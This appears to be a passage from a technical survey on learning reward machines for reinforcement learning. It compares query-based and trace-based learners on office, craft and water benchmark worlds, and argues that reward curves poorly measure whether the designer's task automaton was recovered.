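The choice of questions also mattered. The learner that asked about traces on which two small DFAs disagreed did at least as well as L\*, Dana Angluin's algorithm, which asks about traces to settle individual transitions. Many of L\*'s questions made little difference to the task, but each gave the model another chance to answer incorrectly. When the description left out the rule about drying off, the learner that asked about disagreements did only slightly worse, because the demonstrations supplied the rule.

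Some runs needed 15 rounds of 32 questions, or 480 in total, which is acceptable for a language model but not for a person. The model can also answer carelessly. In one transcript printed in the paper, it accepts a sequence after checking only one of the three rules. If such a mistake leads the learner to accept a forbidden trace, fixed demonstrations may not correct it. Mixtral is an old model, so newer ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

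People may find it easier to compare two traces than to judge one. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, cite evidence that comparisons are more accurate but less informative. In their simulations, the learner asked fewer yes-or-no questions about single traces as the penalty for asking them rose, and it needed about two extra comparisons for each question it avoided. For the same task, L\* needed 11 yes-or-no questions and two checks of a complete automaton.

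Their method assumes only that a designer never prefers a failure to a success. If the designer prefers "co" to "dco", then "dco" could be either a failure or a less preferred success. Hsiung and colleagues' algorithm, REMAP, makes the stronger assumption that the teacher prefers one trace to another exactly when the first has a higher value. If the only values are 0 and 1 and the teacher prefers "co" to "dco", then "dco" must have value 0.

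REMAP sorts traces by comparing them, builds a machine and submits it to the teacher. The teacher either confirms the machine or returns a trace with its correct value. For a machine with n states and v possible values, this takes at most n + v − 1 submissions, or five for the designer's machine. Hsiung and colleagues ran REMAP 100 times on each of 14 tasks, and it always found the right machine when the checks were exact. Sorting N different traces took about 0.21 · N · ln N comparisons, whereas L\* would need N labels. For 1,000 traces, that is roughly 1,460 comparisons, but below about 110 traces, REMAP needs fewer comparisons than L\* needs labels.

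Checking a whole machine is the hardest part for a person. The teacher can test random traces instead. In the coffee task, the five submissions would need up to 255 tests in total for an error of at most 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In the experiments, the reward gap between agents trained on the learned machines and agents trained on the true ones shrank as the number of tests grew. But if random traces rarely contain a broken decoration, they rarely expose a mistake about it. The teacher was a program that knew the true machine, so these numbers measure how many questions the method needs, not how well people would answer them.

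The learner in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* queries how an expert would act after two different histories that end in the same place, and uses no labels or comparisons. If the expert would act differently, the machine must distinguish the two histories. The learner selects pairs of histories that split a sample of the remaining candidate machines as evenly as possible, and queries up to 250 pairs before moving on to histories one step longer.

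On a patrol task in a 4 by 4 grid, 1,152 candidates remained after histories of up to six steps. By 13 steps, selected questions had left only the true machine, apart from the names of its states and symbols, in 29 of 30 trials, while random questions left an average of 378 candidates. The selected questions also took about half the computing time of using every history of up to nine steps (3,545 seconds instead of 7,186). Where only the true machine remained, the learner did not have to choose among candidates, although the engineer still had to set a maximum number of states.

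Going from six steps to 13 can require 1,750 pairs of histories, and the learner needs the probabilities of the expert's actions after each history. To provide those probabilities, a person would have to demonstrate each history many times, and some histories might include a broken decoration.

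## How often is the designer's machine recovered?

Papers on learning task automata seldom report how many runs recovered the designer's machine. They usually report how much reward an agent earned with the learned machine, but an agent can earn full reward with a machine that describes the task incorrectly. The success rate therefore depends on whether success is measured by the machine recovered or the reward earned.

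### Four standards of success

A learned machine can match the designer's in four ways, listed here from strictest to weakest:

1. Same graph: the two machines are identical apart from the names of their states.
2. Same language: they give the same verdict, or the same rewards, on every possible trace, including traces that cannot occur in the environment.
3. Same attainable rewards: they agree on every trace that can occur in the environment at hand.
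4. Same policy: an agent that acts optimally for the learned machine also acts optimally for the designer's.

A machine that meets one of these standards also meets all the weaker ones, but it may fail the stricter ones. Splitting the coffee state into two states that behave identically changes the graph but not the language. If the only decoration is in a sealed room, a machine that ignores decorations has a different language from the designer's but the same attainable rewards. If the decoration is instead in an open corner, far from the coffee and the office, "dco" becomes attainable and the two machines reward it differently, but the agent's best route is the same under both.

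If a learner that always returns a fewest-state machine recovers the designer's language, it also recovers the designer's graph, provided that the designer's machine has no redundant states. Both machines are then the smallest for that language, and the Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that all smallest machines for a language have the same graph.

Most experiments plot a reward curve, the agent's average reward over the course of training, which indirectly tests whether the policy is the same. If the curve reaches the best possible reward, the agent behaves well in the test environment. A lower curve may mean that the machine is wrong, that the agent trained slowly, or that the solver ran out of time.

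### The office, craft and water worlds

Most of the tests come from the 2018 paper in which Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use three of its worlds and report the number of states in the smallest automaton for each task.

| World | Task | States |
|---|---|---|
| Office | deliver coffee | 4 |
| Office | deliver coffee and mail | 6 |
| Office | visit A, B, C and D in order | 6 |
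| Craft | make a plank, stick, cloth or rope | 3 |
| Craft | make shears or a bridge | 5 |
| Craft | get gold | 6 |
| Craft | make a bed or an axe | 7 |
| Craft | get a gem | 8 |
| Water | touch red, green, then blue | 4 |
| Water | touch red, green, blue, then cyan | 5 |
| Water | touch red, then green, and blue at any point | 6 |

The office grid has two coffee squares, six decorations and one square each for the mail, the office and the locations A to D. The craft world is a 39 by 39 grid with five squares for each raw material and two for each tool or workstation. In the water world, the agent steers a ball around a box that contains 12 moving balls in six colours. An agent can fail permanently only in the office grid, by breaking a decoration.

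Xu and colleagues use their own versions of the office and craft worlds, with four tasks in each. They call their craft world Minecraft, and its grid is 21 by 21 squares. Some of their tasks repeat an event. In one, the agent must visit the office, get coffee, return to the office and then go to the mail. Their third test is the driving task, in which a vehicle must obey right-of-way rules on its way to a destination.

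### JIRP

The driving task gives the clearest comparison between a learned machine and the true one. In the typical run that Xu and colleagues describe, JIRP's machine met the third standard but not the first.

The definitions of the driving events show how two such machines can differ. A vehicle that stops at an intersection stays on its road, so no episode can contain a step in which a vehicle on an ordinary road stops and ends up on a priority road. The two machines can therefore handle that combination of events differently without affecting any reward.

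The evidence for the office and Minecraft tasks is reward curves from ten runs and one learned machine per task. JIRP reached optimal policies within 150,000 training steps in the office and 400,000 in Minecraft. The two baselines, which had no learned machine, reached 60 and 50 per cent of the best reward. The curves don't show how many of the ten runs ended with the true machine. They also come from the RPNI variant, so they provide little evidence about the fewest-state rule.

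### ISA

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues ran ISA 20 times per task and compared its reward curves with those of agents given a handcrafted automaton from the start. The curves were close in the office and water worlds. The learner needed an average of 8.7 traces for the coffee task, 29 for coffee and mail, and 55 for visiting four locations in order. In the water world, it needed between 27 and 61 traces.

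In the craft world, the solver had two hours for each attempt to learn an automaton, and it began to run out of time at seven states. With one reinforcement learning method and 20 runs per task, five runs timed out on the bed task, four on the axe task and nine on the gem task. With a simpler version of that method, one run timed out on the bed task and eight on the axe task, so the agent's exploration affects whether the solver finishes. A run that timed out counted as zero reward throughout, so with nine timeouts in 20 runs, the average reward for the gem task could not exceed 0.55.

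Furelos-Blanco and colleagues conclude from the similar curves that the learned automata properly represent the structure of the tasks. They are inferring the language an automaton accepts from the reward an agent earns with it, and the gem task shows that this inference can fail.

### Full reward with states missing

To get a gem, the agent visits wood, a workbench, iron, a toolshed and an axe. It may visit the iron at any point before the toolshed, so three orders are possible, and the smallest automaton that allows all three has eight states. An automaton that allows only one order is a chain of six states.

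ISA starts learning only after the agent's first success, and it adds a later success to its sample only if the current automaton fails to recognize it. In the gem runs that finished, the sample contained 1.2 successful traces on average. Every run had at least one such trace, so at least three-quarters of the runs had exactly one.

When a run has only one successful trace, an automaton never needs more than six states to fit the data. The trace must contain the five events in one of the three orders, and the chain for that order accepts it while rejecting every unfinished trace. ISA returns an automaton with the fewest states, so the runs with one successful trace cannot have ended with the designer's eight-state machine. Yet Furelos-Blanco and colleagues report that when a run finished, its reward curve was similar to the handcrafted automaton's.

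These automata were too strict, because they rejected at least one valid order. An agent that trains on a chain follows that chain, so it probably seldom completed the task in another order and had little chance to correct the mistake. The averages may also favour the simpler automata, because a run that found a second order needed a larger automaton, which takes longer to learn, and so was probably more likely to time out and be left out of the average.

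The axe task allows the same three orders, but its finished runs used 3.3 successful traces on average, enough for one per order. So the evidence against recovery applies only to the gem task, where successful traces were rarer.

A milder version of the problem probably affects the coffee-and-mail task. The coffee, the mail and the office can share squares, so the agent can succeed in six ways. It can collect the two items on separate squares, in either order, and then go to the office. It can collect either item first and find the other at the office. It can also find both items on one square and then go to the office, or find both at the office. Each way needs its own successful trace, and the learner used 3.9 on average, so the learned automata lacked at least two of the six ways on average. Some of these overlaps may never have occurred in the 50 random grids, in which case the learned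 automaton could still have had the same attainable rewards as the designer's.

### Learners with noisy events

Even a reward curve is harder to interpret when event detectors make mistakes. In 2024, Parać and colleagues tested Prob-IRM on the three office tasks, using three sets of 10 random maps for the first two and three sets of 50 for the third. They varied the probability that a detection was correct between 0.5 and 1. They called the learned machines "potentially imperfect" and judged them by reward curves, which often matched those of agents with handcrafted machines.

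The three exceptions were the noisiest setting for coffee and mail and the two noisiest settings for visiting four locations. In the coffee-and-mail case, many agents replaced their machine near the end of training and had to start learning their behaviour again, so the low final reward doesn't show that the last machine was worse. When all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, runs with a probability of 0.5 did not finish within 24 hours, and the practical limit was about 0.75.

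The 2026 version by Parac and colleagues replaced tables with neural networks and added the water world. With noise on the first required event, its agents came close to the reward of agents with handcrafted machines on all six tasks, except mainly when visiting four locations at 80 per cent accuracy, where one difficult set of maps lowered the average. At that accuracy, agents did well with up to three locations, worse with four and very badly with five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a successful episode without errors shrinks exponentially with the length of the task.

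ISA's success depends on how it receives its data. In the same experiments, ISA failed on the four-colour water task even without noise, although it had learned that task in the original experiments in under two minutes of solver time on average. The newer set-up collected many episodes before each update and added all the contradictory traces at once, which made the learning problem so large that the solver timed out.

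In one test, where Parac and colleagues made the coffee, decoration and office sensors noisy at the same time, the agent earned more reward with the learned machine than with the designer's. The designer's machine has an edge straight from the start to success, for maps where coffee and office share a square. The coffee and office sensors can both fire by mistake at any step, so the agent's belief that it has finished keeps growing, and the episode ends once that belief reaches one half. If the chance of this were 1 per cent per step, the episode would end after 69 steps. The belief grew more slowly with the learned machine, so fewer episodes ended early.

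A machine that differs from the designer's can thus produce a better reward curve. This is useful for training an agent, but it makes a high curve weak evidence that the learner has recovered the task.

### Stochastic rewards and observed policies

Corazza and colleagues use a version of the second standard for rewards that fluctuate. They count two stochastic reward machines as equivalent if both have the same expected reward at every step of every trace, even if the rewards vary by different amounts. They prove that equivalent machines lead to the same optimal policy. The machine for their Mining task has five states: a start state, one for having the equipment, one for having gold, one for having platinum, and a final state. In the Mining and Harvest experiments, they measure only how well agents perform.

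Learners that observe an expert's behaviour instead of rewards have to aim for the fourth standard, because they cannot use behaviour to tell apart two machines with the same optimal policy. Shehab and colleagues prove that their 2025 method recovers the true machine up to this equivalence, provided the expert's behaviour is known after every history up to a sufficient length.

Explicit recovery rates in this literature come mainly from learners that can query a teacher or expert, such as REMAP and the learner that selects pairs of histories on the patrol task.

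The table brings these results together. "Reward curves" includes other measures of how well the agent performed.

| Method | Tie-breaker | Test | Standard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JIRP, Xu and colleagues | state merging in the experiments | driving | same attainable rewards | met in one typical run |
| JIRP, Xu and colleagues | state merging in the experiments | office, Minecraft | reward curves | optimal reward, 10 runs |
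| ISA, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues | fewest states, then fewest rules | office, craft, water | reward curves | close to handcrafted automata; up to 9 of 20 runs timed out |
| Prob-IRM, Parać and colleagues | rule length plus penalties | office | reward curves | close to handcrafted machines, with three exceptions |
| Prob-IRM, Parac and colleagues | rule length plus penalties | office, water | reward curves | close on most tasks; poor on five locations at 80 per cent accuracy |
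| Stochastic machines, Corazza and colleagues | fewest states within a noise tolerance | Mining, Harvest | reward curves | better than existing learners under noise |
| Observed policies, Shehab and colleagues | limit on states | mathematical proof | same policy | guaranteed with enough of the expert's policy |
| Selected questions to an expert | limit on states | patrol | same graph | 29 of 30 trials |
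| REMAP, Hsiung and colleagues | answers from a teacher | 14 tasks | same language | all runs, with exact checks |

### Recovery is cheap to check

Researchers who built the test tasks have the reference machines, so they could compare the learned machines with them directly. A program can compare the languages of two eight-state automata by following both at once on every event and checking at most 64 pairs of states for a pair where one accepts and the other rejects.

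Checking attainable rewards takes only slightly more work. The program also tracks the agent's square and follows only moves that are possible on the map. For the office grid and two reward machines with three states each, there are 108 × 3 × 3 = 972 combinations to search.

The same argument shortens the episodes needed for JIRP's convergence guarantee. If two such machines disagree on any attainable trace, the shortest route to a disagreement never visits the same combination twice, so it takes at most 972 steps, whereas the JIRP theorem requires episodes of about 2.6 × 10³³ steps. The 1,000-step episodes that Xu and colleagues used in the office would therefore have been long enough to guarantee convergence on a three-state task if the learner had been exact.

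Parac and colleagues have published the learned machines and solver logs from every run, so anyone could calculate a recovery rate for their experiments.

### What success on these tasks can show

People who work with automata wrote the test tasks. In almost all of them, the agent must visit a few places in a fixed or partly fixed order, which takes few states. A learner that prefers small machines should do well on such tasks even if most tasks that people care about need larger ones. The tests can therefore show that the rule works when the designer's machine has few states, but not how often designers' machines are that small.

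Reusing the same tasks adds to the problem. Parać and colleagues chose the office world partly because other researchers had used it, which makes results easy to compare. But even if ten papers succeed on the coffee task, they provide evidence about only that task.

The tests also supply many examples of failure. In the office, six of the 108 squares hold decorations, so a wandering agent soon breaks one. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues had ISA wait for a first success before learning, because in tasks with frequent failures it kept revising its description of how to fail. A designer has more reason to worry about a prohibition that the agent rarely violates, but none of the three worlds in the first table contains one, and the craft and water tasks contain no prohibitions.

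The agent's reward is a reasonable measure of a machine meant to help the agent, provided nobody uses the machine anywhere else. But Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also present reuse in other tasks as an advantage of learned automata, and reuse depends on traces that the first environment may not allow.

Suppose the task is to collect coffee, then collect mail, then go to the office. In the first building, a one-way corridor leads past the coffee, the mail and the office in that order, so every episode produces "c", then "cm", then "cmo" (with m for mail). A two-state machine that accepts at the first office visit gets all of these right. The designer's machine has four states, but both machines lead to the same attainable rewards and the same policy.

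In a second building, the agent can walk anywhere, so all 27 traces of three events are possible. The designer's machine accepts only "cmo", while the two-state machine accepts all 19 traces that include an office visit, so the two machines differ on 18 of the 27. An agent that trains on the two-state machine goes straight to the office and gets no reward, although its reward curve in the first building was perfect.

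Training on many random maps, as ISA and Prob-IRM do in the office, makes this kind of error less likely. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues chose random maps because they could easily have designed a set that led the learner to the intended automaton. But they measured reward on the same maps that had supplied the traces. A better test would freeze the learned automaton, use it to train a new agent on maps that had supplied no traces, and score that agent by the designer's rewards.
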